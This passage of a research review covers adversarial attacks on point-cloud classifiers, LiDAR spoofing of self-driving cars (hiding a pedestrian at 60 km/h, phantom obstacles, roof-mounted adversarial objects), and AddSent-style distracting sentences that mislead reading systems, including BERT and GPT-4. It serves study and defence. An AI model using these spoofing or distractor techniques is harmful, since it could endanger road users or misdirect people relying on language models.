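On ModelNet10, a ten-class object dataset, MAT-Adv fooled an undefended PointNet 88.8% of the time. It still succeeded 76.2% of the time against outlier removal, 75.4% against DUP-Net, 55.6% against IF-Defense and 52.9% against adversarial training. Tang and colleagues computed the attack without using any of these defences, so an attacker who adapted it to one of them could probably succeed more often.

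However, the budget let points move by up to 0.45, nine times as far as in the DeepSym tests, which makes it less certain that every object kept its correct label. Tang and colleagues compared the visibility of their changes with that of other attacks only at a budget of 0.18. The attack can also be defended against, despite the word "undefendable" in the paper's title. On another dataset, ShapeNet Part, adversarial training held the attack's success rate to 29.1%, while two older attacks succeeded 58.8% and 64.6% of the time.

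### Three defences from 2026

None of the three newer defences below was tested against MAT-Adv. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PWAVEP*, published in February, look for changes that vary sharply from one point to the next. Their defence links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours. For one coordinate, with value $h_i$ at point $i$, roughness is the sum over all links

$$\sum_{(i,j)}(h_i-h_j)^2$$

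Raising every point on a flat table top by 0.02 leaves this sum unchanged. Raising half the points by 0.02 and lowering the other half by 0.02 adds 0.0016 for every link between a raised and a lowered point. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that attackers who want to go unnoticed will prefer the second kind of change, because it looks like fine surface noise and leaves the overall shape intact.

PWAVEP is a defence that needs no training. It separates rapid from gradual variation around each point using wavelets, which are filters that respond to variation at a particular scale and place. It ranks points by how strongly the classifier's loss depends on their rapid variation and by how unusual their spacing is. It then deletes the top 1% and removes the most suspicious band of rapid variation from the next 9%.

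Five attacks reduced the accuracy of an undefended PointNet on ModelNet40 to between 0% and 5.3%, and the PWAVEP defence raised it to between 66.5% and 83.8%. The paper's headline figure of 97% applies only to ShapeNet, and the best result on ModelNet40 was 91.1%, for PointNet under a separate attack that adds points. PWAVEP did worst on PointNet against HiT-ADV, probably because that attack moves neighbouring points together. Li, Wang and colleagues describe their attacker as white-box, but the attacker had access only to the classifier and didn't attack through PWAVEP. An attacker who knew about PWAVEP could make only gradual changes in shape, much as MAT-Adv does.

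APC, which Jung and colleagues published in April, learns to reverse attacks. After outlier removal, a small network uses each point's neighbours and the overall shape to predict a shift that should cancel the attacker's. The network trains on pairs of clean and attacked clouds, and learns to match both the clean cloud's geometry and the features that the classifier computes from it.

The table shows PointNet's accuracy (in per cent) on ModelNet40 in the tests by Jung and colleagues.

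| Defence | No attack | Average over 11 attacks | HiT-ADV | Deleted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 6.0 | 0.9 | 36.1 |
| Outlier removal | 86.3 | 65.8 | 16.7 | 38.6 |
| DUP-Net | 85.5 | 72.3 | 31.1 | 44.6 |
| IF-Defense | 84.8 | 80.6 | 83.6 | 58.3 |
| Adversarial training | 85.9 | 76.1 | 51.6 | 59.1 |
| APC | 86.6 | **84.7** | **85.9** | **79.4** |

Jung and colleagues trained APC on three of the eleven attacks, including HiT-ADV and point deletion. It still scored 85.3% on the eight attacks it had not seen, so this training doesn't explain its high average. Its lead over IF-Defense was 2.3 points on those eight, compared with 4.1 across all eleven. APC also didn't transfer equally well to every classifier. When they trained it with a different classifier and then used it to protect PointNet, accuracy was 77.2%, below IF-Defense's 80.6%.

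The larger problem is that the attacks targeted the classifier alone, without APC. DUP-Net scores 72.3% in the same table, yet it failed completely against an attacker who took it into account. APC may be even easier to attack because it is an ordinary neural network. An attacker can compute gradients through it as if it were the classifier's first few layers, and treat the outlier removal before it as a mask. The 84.7% shows that APC can undo a wide range of attacks not designed to counter it.

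In May, Alonso, Li and Li (2026), in *Beyond Defenses*, proposed a training method called MAPR that leaves out both cleaning and attacked examples. It gives the classifier 17 extra numbers per point, which describe the local curvature and how the points are spread at several scales. During training, it also compares each cloud $X$ with a slightly rotated and jittered copy $X'$, and penalises

$$\frac{D(p,p')}{\|\Phi(X)-\Phi(X')\|^2+\epsilon}$$

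where $D$ measures how much the predicted probabilities $p$ and $p'$ differ, $\Phi$ stands for the extra numbers and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is large if the prediction changes a lot while the geometry barely changes.

Averaged over five classifiers and eight attacks, MAPR raised accuracy by 20.02 points on ModelNet40 and 8.83 points on ScanObjectNN. The gains varied widely between attacks. Under PGD with an $L_\infty$ limit, PointNet's accuracy rose from 11.4% to 32.8% on ModelNet40, but only from 1.5% to 6.0% on ScanObjectNN.

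Alonso and colleagues attacked the trained models themselves, which is a better test than attacking a classifier without its defence. But they don't say whether the attacks computed gradients through the 17 extra numbers, which change whenever a point moves. An attack that held these numbers fixed would not account for how those changes affect the model's output.

Some of the paper's results suggest that the direct attacks were too weak. Without MAPR, DGCNN classified 7.5% of objects correctly under a direct PGD attack and 39.2% under one transferred from other models. With MAPR, the figures were 50.2% and 47.2%, so the transferred attack did more damage than the direct one. PointMLP, another of the five classifiers, showed the same reversal. This is a common sign of obfuscated gradients. However, the paper doesn't give budgets for the test attacks, and the transferred attack may have had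 a larger one.

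## Attacks on the laser scanners of self-driving cars

The attacks on point clouds described so far edit a list of coordinates in a computer. On a road, the attacker has no access to that list and has to change what the sensor measures. Most self-driving cars rely on LiDAR (light detection and ranging), which fires laser pulses in many known directions and times the echoes. If an echo takes time $t$ to return, the surface that reflected it is at distance

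$$r=\frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. An echo after 40 nanoseconds, for example, comes from 6 metres away. The pulse's direction and the distance together give one point, and a full sweep of pulses gives a point cloud.

### What the physics allows

Someone editing a file can move any point in any direction. An attacker with a laser can only send the sensor a false echo, which changes the measured distance but not the direction. With the sensor at the origin, a point $x$ moves to

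$$x'=x+\delta\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}$$

where $\delta$ is the error in the distance. The false echoes also reach only some of the beams. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, measured this in a laboratory on the Velodyne VLP-16, a LiDAR with 16 lasers. They could reliably place about 60 false points, all within 8 degrees horizontally. A real car a few metres ahead returns about 2,000 points across about 15 degrees, according to Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*.

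The way solid objects block light also constrains attackers. Each pulse bounces off the nearest surface, so a scan of a real car shows only its near side, with a gap behind it. False points block no light, so beams passing between them still reach the road and anything else behind them.

These physical limits replace a distance budget. Sun, Cao and colleagues point out that people don't look at the point cloud, so the attacker doesn't need to keep the change small. There is also little doubt about the right answer, because an empty road stays empty whatever the sensor measures.

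### Inventing a car

Cao and colleagues first tried false points without optimising them. They replayed recorded patterns, tested 100 angles and generated 100 random shapes, but Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, never detected an obstacle.

The attackers then used the detector's parameters to choose where to place the false points. Apollo divides the ground into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and describes each cell by features such as the number of points and their greatest height. A neural network then estimates how likely each cell is to be part of an obstacle. The attackers searched for the arrangement of false points that most raised these estimates, within the limits they had measured. Following gradients alone worked only 30% of the time because the search got stuck, but starting it from many sampled positions raised the success rate to about 75%.

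The team used a real laser indoors to produce and record false points, then simulated the road test by merging these points with Apollo's recordings of streets in Sunnyvale, California. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacle made a moving car brake hard and kept another waiting at a traffic light.

A detector can mistake 60 laser points for a car that should have 2,000. Sun, Cao and colleagues traced this to the fact that a real car also returns few points when it is far away or mostly hidden by another object. They took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 distant ones from KITTI, a collection of road recordings, and moved each set to between 5 and 8 metres from the sensor, with nothing in front. Three detectors of different designs reported a car every time, nearly always with about the same confidence as before. The detectors could recognise part of a car but didn't check whether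 anything was hiding the rest.

An attacker can exploit this without access to the detector by imitating the points of a partly hidden car. With more than 60 false points, the attack succeeded over 80% of the time on all three detectors. By contrast, 20 patterns optimised against Apollo by the older method fooled neither of the other two detectors. Most of these tests were also digital. The researchers produced only two patterns with a real laser. When inserted into recorded data, these succeeded between 75% and 98% of the time, depending on the detector.

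### Checking whether beams pass through

Sun, Cao and colleagues turned the missing check into a defence called CARLO. For each car that the detector reports, CARLO takes all the beams that point towards the car's bounding box and computes

$$g=\frac{\text{points behind the box}}{\text{points in front of, inside and behind the box}}$$

Suppose 200 beams point at the box. If a real car stops 190 of them and 10 pass through, $g$ is 0.05. If the car is fake, made up of 60 false points, and the other 140 beams reach something behind it, $g$ is 0.7. For unclear cases, CARLO runs a slower test that estimates how much of the box's volume the beams crossed freely.

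CARLO cut the attack's success rate from over 95% to below 9.5% when the attacker had 200 points, and to 5.5% on average over smaller and larger numbers of points. At most 0.5% of the cars it rejected were real, and all of those were at least 40 metres away. A second defence labels each point as seen from the sensor, where a hidden car appears right beside whatever hides it, and retrains the detector to use these labels. This lowered the average success rate to 2.3%.

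The team also used their knowledge of how CARLO works to attack it, trying to make the detector draw a smaller box with less empty space in it. This failed, but the attack could only move the false points as a block, so a more flexible attack might do better. They conceded that no software check could detect an attacker who could place around 1,500 points where a real car would have them.

### What newer sensors changed

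Three years later, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) passed that number in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, using better optics to place more than 6,000 false points in the VLP-16's scan, across more than 80 degrees. They replaced roughly nine in ten of the points within that angle, which would leave few beams to pass through a false car and reveal that it was fake.

But they also found that this result depends heavily on the sensor. Nearly all earlier studies had used the VLP-16. The team measured false points on seven models, and only the VLP-16 let them draw a shape of their choice. Many newer LiDARs randomly vary the timing of their pulses, so an attacker can't predict when to send an echo, and each false point lands at a random distance along its beam. The typical error was 1.5 metres on one model and tens of metres on others.

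The researchers put these measured errors into a simulation with PointPillars, a common detector, trained on five different sets of road data. The table shows the percentage of the time it reported the false car.

| Training data | Regular timing | Random timing, average of five sensors |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100 | 30 |
| Waymo | 100 | 16 |
| Apollo | 88 | **10** |
| Lyft | 100 | 90 |
| nuScenes | 100 | 100 |

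Random timing protects some detectors but barely protects others. The versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes data reported a car from as few as ten points, so even a badly scattered pattern was enough to fool them.

Some newer sensors also mark their pulses with a fingerprint and reject echoes that don't match it. In the model that the team tested, only about 100 false points got through. Fingerprinting hardly hindered attacks that make a detector see a nonexistent car, since 100 points are enough for most detectors to report one. It was much more effective against attacks that hide a real car, because the attacker has to displace nearly all of the car's points. Manufacturers added both features to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other, not for security. A more complex fingerprint would need more laser energy, which eye-safety limits restrict.

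### Making real objects disappear

Hiding a real obstacle is more dangerous than creating a fake one, because the car may drive into the hidden obstacle. The attack in *You Can't See Me* (2022) shifts an object's points so close to the sensor that the sensor discards them as unreliable. The attacker must predict when the sensor will emit its pulses, so randomizing their timing defeats the attack. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues instead flooded the sensor with false echoes, which scatter the object's points at random and require no prediction. In an outdoor test, this hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds.

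Earlier tests had used stationary sensors or vehicles moving at no more than 5 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, mounted LiDARs on a human-driven car that travelled at up to 60 km/h along a private road towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. A roadside device tracked the car from about 110 metres away. The team also refined the attack to get past fingerprints. In stationary tests on two fingerprinted sensors, the refined attack removed at least 96% of the points in the target area, while the earlier version removed at most about 20%.

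The table gives the attack's success rate at 60 km/h and the rate at which the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack, both in per cent. The two sensors used different detectors.

| Distance to pedestrian | Random timing: attack | Random timing: no attack | Fingerprint: attack | Fingerprint: no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 100 | 6 | 100 | 0 |
| 40–50 m | 100 | 11 | 100 | 30 |
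| 30–40 m | 100 | 0 | 87 | 47 |
| 20–30 m | 96 | 0 | 50 | 51 |
| 10–20 m | 85 | 0 | 72 | 50 |

The results for random timing are strong. The attack hid the pedestrian almost all the way to 20 metres, which is the braking distance at that speed, not counting the driver's reaction time. The results for the fingerprinted sensor are convincing only at longer range, because between 20 and 30 metres the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without the attack.

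In a separate test, the team attacked a small vehicle driven by Autoware, another open-source system. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. Under attack, it drove into the inflatable car at no more than 5 km/h. The attack also made it stop for a nonexistent wall when travelling at up to 15 km/h. This vehicle carried an older LiDAR with neither protection, so the study did not test an attack on a fast, self-driving vehicle with a modern sensor.

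The work from 2023 and 2025 confirms that attackers can hide objects, including from newer sensors. It also shows that the older results on fake cars apply mainly to older sensors and to detectors that accept very few points as a car.

Flooding leaves a distinctive random pattern, and Sato, Suzuki and colleagues suggest that a car should detect this pattern and slow down. Recovering the scene is harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that a flooded point cloud is close to random noise, so it reconstructs the scene from the full light signal that the sensor received. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a chip that adds a fingerprint to both the strength and the timing of each pulse. When applied to measured sensor data, the fingerprinting protected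 73% of the point cloud under attack.

Fingerprinting a laser scanner's pulses should not help against mirror attacks, because the mirror reflects the scanner's own pulses. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to add and remove objects in the scans, in tests at low speed and in clear, dry weather. *MirrorGuard* (2026) describes software that deletes the phantom points. Autoware kept a phantom obstacle in the vehicle's path in 41 of 85 scans without this software and in one scan with it.

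### An object on the roof

An attacker can also change the scene instead of interfering with the sensor. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (Tu, Ren et al., 2020) presents an object that hides a car from LiDAR detectors when placed on the car's roof. Because the object is solid, its points have none of the physical inconsistencies of false echoes, so a check like CARLO would not detect it.

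The design starts from a sphere made of 320 small triangles, whose corners the attacker can move. The finished object can be up to 1.4 metres wide and 1 metre tall. A program simulates the beams that would hit it on the roof of a recorded car and runs the detector on the result. A detector first proposes many possible boxes for each car, and the attack has to suppress all of them, so it minimises

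$$L=-\sum_{j}\mathrm{IoU}_j\,\ln(1-s_j)+\lambda L_{\text{smooth}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the detector's confidence in box $j$, and $\mathrm{IoU}_j$ is the volume or area that the box shares with the true one, divided by the total that the two cover together. A well-placed box with a confidence of 0.9 adds about 2.3 to the loss, and one with a confidence of 0.1 adds about 0.1. The last term keeps the surface smooth. Tu and colleagues optimised one object over many cars and scenes so that it would also work on other cars.

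The table shows the share of previously detected cars that each detector missed, in per cent.

| Detector | What it processes | Object made for this detector | Object made for PIXOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | Small boxes, marked full or empty | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| PIXOR, density version | Small boxes with point densities | **80.9** | 66.0 |
| PointPillars | Vertical columns of points | 57.5 | 8.2 |
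| PointRCNN | Individual points | 32.3 | 20.1 |

The paper describes the cars as invisible, but a car counted as missed if no predicted box reached an IoU of 0.7 with it. A detector that found the car but misjudged its outline could therefore be recorded as missing it. Against PointRCNN, the attack almost never worked on cars close to the sensor, which matter most for braking.

An unaltered couch on the roof also made PIXOR miss 23.3% of cars. After the attackers rotated the couch, shifted it slightly and moved parts of its surface by up to 3 centimetres, PIXOR missed 68.6%. Training PIXOR with random objects on car roofs lowered the success rate of the original attack from 77.3% to 14.4%, and adversarial training lowered it to 10.8%. Accuracy on normal scenes barely changed. These defence figures are more reliable than many in this field because Tu and colleagues designed a new object against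 each retrained detector.

All of this was simulated using KITTI recordings. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes a physical test in which researchers 3D-printed an object designed to evade detection and drove a LiDAR past it. Apollo missed the object in all 36 frames, but it also missed a plain box in 6 of 18 frames, so part of the effect may arise because such objects are hard to detect. In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025), Cheng, Zhang and colleagues found that results like these often fail to reproduce because setups and hardware differ, but they built a common testing framework and got simulated attacks to work on a physical LiDAR.

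### Adding a camera

A camera can help expose spoofing, because a car made of false echoes doesn't appear in its images. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) confirmed that combining the two sensors makes simple spoofing harder, but also introduced the frustum attack, which keeps the data from the two sensors consistent. A camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly, so false points in line with a real car can match the image and still place the car at the wrong distance. The attack needs precise control over the false points, which Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues achieved only on the VLP-16.

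When an attack hides a pedestrian from the LiDAR, the camera still records them, so the outcome depends on which sensor the system gives more weight. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, finds a path from a hidden object to a collision only where LiDAR dominates the combined result and the attack continues at close range. A network doesn't necessarily use extra input. Sun, Cao and colleagues tested two detectors that combine different views of the same LiDAR data. Both were as easy to fool as a single-view detector, because one view dominated the decision.

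A physical object can target a car's camera and LiDAR at once, as the adversarial traffic cone in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* did. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues call sensor fusion far from sufficient as a defence and cite their crash with the inflatable car. But the vehicle that crashed used only LiDAR to detect obstacles, so the test can't show whether a camera would have prevented the crash.

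## AddSent: a misleading sentence at the end of a passage

Changing a single word in a passage can change the right answer to a question about it. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) illustrates this with "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", which differ by only two words but describe different people and years. The closest equivalent of faint noise in an image would be a paraphrase, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. Programs at the time couldn't paraphrase reliably enough for this, because most edits to a sentence change its meaning.

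Jia and Liang added a sentence to the end of a passage and left the rest unchanged. The new sentence could be about anything, as long as it didn't contradict the correct answer. One SQuAD question asks for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. BiDAF, a well-known reading system of the time, correctly answered "John Elway" from the original passage. After Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", BiDAF answered "Jeff Dean".

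Jia and Liang admitted that putting the sentence at the end was somewhat arbitrary. But readers expect the first sentence of a paragraph to introduce its topic, and a sentence added in the middle might separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

Jia and Liang wanted to find out whether systems with high SQuAD scores understood what they read or had only learned to match keywords and pick an answer of the right type. AddSent requires knowing the question in advance, which would often be unrealistic for a real attacker, but they weren't trying to model one.

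### Oversensitivity and overstability

Jia and Liang argued that their attack exploits the opposite weakness to attacks on images. Attacks on images exploit what they call oversensitivity, where a classifier no longer recognizes a panda in an altered photograph that still shows one. Their own attack exploits overstability, because the reading system treats a sentence about the Champ Bowl as if it meant the same as one about the Super Bowl.

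The two attacks look alike from the answers alone, since in both the right answer stays the same and the model's answer changes. Overstability is an explanation of the error: the system mistakes the added sentence for one that answers the question.

A more direct test is to change the meaning of the question and see whether the answer stays the same. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues did this in *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), using a system that answers questions about pictures. They asked how symmetrical the white bricks on either side of a building were, and it correctly answered "very". It gave the same answer when they asked how spherical they were. They also replaced the subjects of questions with unrelated nouns such as "childhood" or "tweet". The system's answer didn't change for 75.6% of the questions it had originally got right.

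Image classifiers can be overstable too. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that deep networks ignore many changes that matter for their task. This is the same failure as over-robustness in graphs, and defending against oversensitivity can make it worse. If an attacker can change a handwritten 3 into a 5 without using the full budget, a classifier that never changes its answer within that budget must call the 5 a 3. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a digit classifier certified to be 87% accurate within a budget of 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered digits by hand within that budget, trying to make people read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the altered images.

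So a model can have both weaknesses. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading test, measures them separately. The systems it tested lost some accuracy when the questions were reworded, and more when the passage contained misleading text that resembled the question.

### The four steps of AddSent

Jia and Liang's main attack, AddSent, builds its sentence from the question. The table follows two of their examples.

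| Stage | Television example | Tesla example |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | What ABC division handles domestic television distribution? | What city did Tesla move to in 1880? |
| Altered question | What NBC division handles foreign television distribution? | What city did Tadakatsu move to in 1881? |
| Invented answer | Central Park | Chicago |
| Raw statement | The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution. | Tadakatsu moved the city of Chicago to in 1881. |
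| Repaired statement | – | Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881. |

The first step changes the question so that the finished sentence won't answer the original one. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites from WordNet, a database of word meanings, so "domestic" becomes "foreign". It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word of the same grammatical kind in GloVe, which represents each word as a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists, so "ABC" becomes "NBC". If the program finds nothing to replace, it leaves the passage unchanged.

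In the second step, the program picks a fake answer of the same type as the correct one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, such as people and dates, and chose one fake answer for each. The fake answer for every person is "Jeff Dean". The correct answer to the television question was a proper noun that the program couldn't classify more specifically, so it used the fake answer for that type, "Central Park".

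The third step uses about 50 handwritten grammar rules to combine the altered question and the invented answer into a statement. The rules don't cover every case, as the raw Tesla sentence shows.

In the fourth step, five paid online workers each repair the raw sentence independently, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer. AddSent tries each of the approved sentences (up to five) on the system under attack and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If no sentence is approved, AddSent leaves the passage unchanged.

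For a set $D$ of passages $p$ with questions $q$ and correct answers $a$, the system's score under attack is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D}\;\min_{s\in S}\;F_1\big(f(p+s,\,q),\,a\big)$$

where $f$ is the system, $S$ is the set of approved sentences for that question, and $p+s$ is the passage with sentence $s$ at the end. The approval step does the job of a distance budget, because people check that the right answer hasn't changed.

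### One attack without access and two that search

AddSent needs at most five queries per question and uses only the system's answers. A variant called AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random, without querying the system, so every system gets the same altered passages.

AddAny needs much more access and drops the requirement of grammatical English. It searches for any ten words that mislead the system, starting from ten random common words. It goes through the ten positions in random order and tries about 30 replacements at each, consisting of 20 random common words and every word of the question. It keeps the replacement that most reduces the system's expected score:

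$$\sum_{\hat a}P(\hat a\mid p+s,\,q)\;F_1(\hat a,a)$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the system gives to each possible answer $\hat a$. Using probabilities lets the search detect that a word helps the attack even when the system's answer doesn't change. Suppose a new word lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.7, and the other possible answers share no words with it. The system still gives the correct answer and scores 100, but its expected score drops from 90 to 70.

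One pass over the ten positions takes about 300 queries. AddAny stops as soon as the system's answer shares no words with the correct one. If three passes don't achieve this, it adds four new random sequences and makes up to three more passes over all five. In a five-word example, the search turned "spring attention income getting reached" into "tesla move move other george", and the system answered "george".

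AddCommon works the same way but draws only on common words, without adding the words of the question to the list.

### How far the scores fell

Jia and Liang developed the attacks on two systems, BiDAF and Match-LSTM, using a single model and an ensemble of several trained copies for each. The table gives F1 scores on 1,000 random SQuAD questions, with human scores for comparison.

| Attack | Match-LSTM | Match-LSTM ensemble | BiDAF | BiDAF ensemble | People |
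|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 | – |
| AddAny | **7.6** | **11.7** | **4.8** | **2.7** | – |

AddAny reduced the four systems' average score to 6.7. AddCommon's success is harder to explain by overstability, since a string of common words hardly resembles an answer to the question. The systems were probably also oversensitive to meaningless text.

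Jia and Liang then ran AddSent on twelve other published systems they hadn't used while designing it. Across all sixteen systems, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. AddOneSent lowered it to 46.6, so even a sentence chosen without regard to the system caused most of the drop.

Scores on the original questions predicted robustness poorly. The BiDAF ensemble scored 80.0 without an attack and 34.2 under AddSent, while the Dynamic Chunk Reader scored 69.3 and 37.8. The two versions of Mnemonic Reader scored highest under AddSent, at 46.2 and 46.6. Jia and Liang suggested that this was because Mnemonic Reader compares distant parts of the passage, which may help it gather all the evidence for the correct answer.

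The AddSent sentences chosen for one system worked almost as well on the others. When Jia and Liang tried them on the other three systems in the table, scores were between 31.6 and 40.3. AddAny's word strings transferred less well, with scores between 25.0 and 60.9. The early stop may be part of the reason, as it probably was for the point-cloud attacks that stopped at the boundary between two classes.

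### Why AddOneSent is the fairer test of people

To check whether the added sentences also misled people, Jia and Liang showed each passage and question to three online workers and took the majority answer. People's scores fell by 13.1 points under AddSent and by 3.4 under AddOneSent.

Most of the larger drop in human scores comes from how AddSent picks its sentence. It keeps the worst result from up to five versions of a passage, and people sometimes make mistakes whatever the passage contains. If a group of three gives a wrong answer by accident 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of five groups does so is $1-0.95^5$, or about 23%, even if all five read the same unaltered passage. A trained system normally gives the same answer every time it reads the same passage, so this effect doesn't lower its score. AddOneSent uses only one version, so it gives a better comparison between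 people and systems. It lowered human scores by 3.4 points and the sixteen systems' scores by 28.8 points on average.

The errors support this explanation. When people answered a question correctly at first but incorrectly under AddSent, only 27.3% of their wrong answers came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% for the four main systems.

Jia and Liang also read 100 of the added sentences that had misled the BiDAF ensemble. Only one contradicted the correct answer, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven had minor grammar mistakes. They found no contradictions in 100 of AddAny's strings, but they didn't test people on those. They said AddAny needs too many queries to run against a person, though they could have shown people the strings made for one of the systems.

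### Which questions survived

The four systems did better on questions that repeated the wording of the passage. Of the questions the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly under AddSent, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. A close match probably helps because the sentence with the real answer then resembles the question more than the added sentence does.

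The BiDAF ensemble also withstood the attack more often on short questions. Questions of at most eight words made up 32.7% of its successes and 11.8% of its failures. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question. If the question is long, the added sentence still shares many words with it, but if the question is short, the change may make the sentence irrelevant. Changing "Hamlet" in "Who wrote Hamlet?", for example, leaves only "wrote" for the system to match.

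Of the 100 misleading sentences that Jia and Liang examined, 75 changed a name from the question, 33 used the opposite of a word in the question, and 17 changed a number or date. Some made more than one of these changes. A small change was often enough to mislead the system. For example, when the sentence "Tanzania is curbing corruption" was added to the passage, the system answered the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?" with "corruption".

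BiDAF chooses the first and last words of an answer separately, so an answer can start in the original passage and end in the added sentence. In 5.0% of its failures, the single version of BiDAF returned more than 29 words, longer than any correct answer in SQuAD's development set.

### The words a system relies on

Mudrakarta and colleagues looked more closely at why some added sentences work and others don't. They studied a stronger system from 2018 and measured how much each word of a question contributed to its answer. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from an empty question $x'$ and gradually turns it into the real one, $x$. Along the way, it adds up the effect of each part of the input:

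$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the probability of the system's answer, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 for the empty question to 1 for the full one. The contributions add up to the difference in $F$ between the full question and the empty one.

The attack succeeded in 508 of 1,000 pairs of a question and an AddSent sentence. The system had answered every question correctly without the added sentence. The success rate was 37% when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that the system relied on heavily, and 60% otherwise. This fits the idea of overstability, because a sentence seems to pass as an answer if it contains the few words that the system relies on.

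An attacker could therefore keep those words and change others. For a question asking who was Count of Melfi, the sentence "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" failed, but "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi" misled the system. Mudrakarta and colleagues gave only five such examples and didn't test the improved attack on a larger set. In three of the five, they also moved the sentence to the start of the passage, so it is unclear how much keeping the words helped.

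Jia (2020) traced part of the problem to SQuAD itself in the doctoral thesis *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*. Because the answer is always in the passage, a system only has to find the text that seems most related to the question, without deciding whether that text answers it. If a question asks for a year and the passage mentions only one, the system can answer correctly without understanding the question or the passage.

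### Later systems

Newer systems scored much higher on the original questions but still did much worse under attack. In Jia's tests, an ensemble based on BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 91.5 without an attack, about one point below people. It scored 70.7 under AddOneSent and 61.1 under AddSent, more than 18 points below people in both cases.

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) still used AddSent as a test in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*. They trained ELECTRA-base, a 110-million-parameter language model from 2020, on ordinary SQuAD questions. Under AddSent, the share of its answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 85.5% to 68.9%. Misleading text also affects much larger models. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), plausible fake paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 score by 7 to 14 points, and *Sieve and Sage* (2026) reports that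 distracting documents still lower a language model's accuracy.

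## Retraining reading systems, and the attacks that still worked

The obvious defence against AddSent is to train a reading system on passages that contain misleading sentences, which Jia and Liang tried with BiDAF. Running the whole attack on every training question would have cost too much, so they ran only the automatic steps and left the grammar mistakes in. They trained BiDAF from scratch on both the original and altered passages.

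A variant of the attack, AddSentMod, tests what the retrained model had learned. It works the same way but puts the added sentence at the start of the passage and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The table gives F1 scores.

| Test | Ordinary training | Training with AddSent examples |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | **70.4** |
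| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Jia and Liang concluded that BiDAF had only learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. More likely, it learned to recognise AddSent's sentences by their position and the names in them. It can't have ignored the last sentence every time, because some ordinary questions have their answer there and its score without an attack barely fell.

### Varying the position and the fake answers

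Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tried to remove both clues. Their version, AddSentDiverse, inserts the sentence at a random place in the passage. It draws each fake answer from all the SQuAD training answers of the same type, so "Jeff Dean" is no longer the fake answer whenever the real one is a person. Such passages made up a fifth of the training data for a stronger BiDAF. This model represents words with ELMo, which takes the surrounding sentence into account.

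| Training data | No attack | Sentence last (AddSent) | Sentence first | Random place | First, new fake answers (AddSentMod) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | **79.6** | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | **77.5** | **76.0** | **77.1** |

Varying the position of the distracting sentence produced most of the gain. A system trained with random positions but AddSent's fixed fake answers still scored 73.7 on AddSentMod. Training with the sentence always at the start created the opposite weakness: the system scored 79.8 when the sentence came first and 60.2 when it came last.

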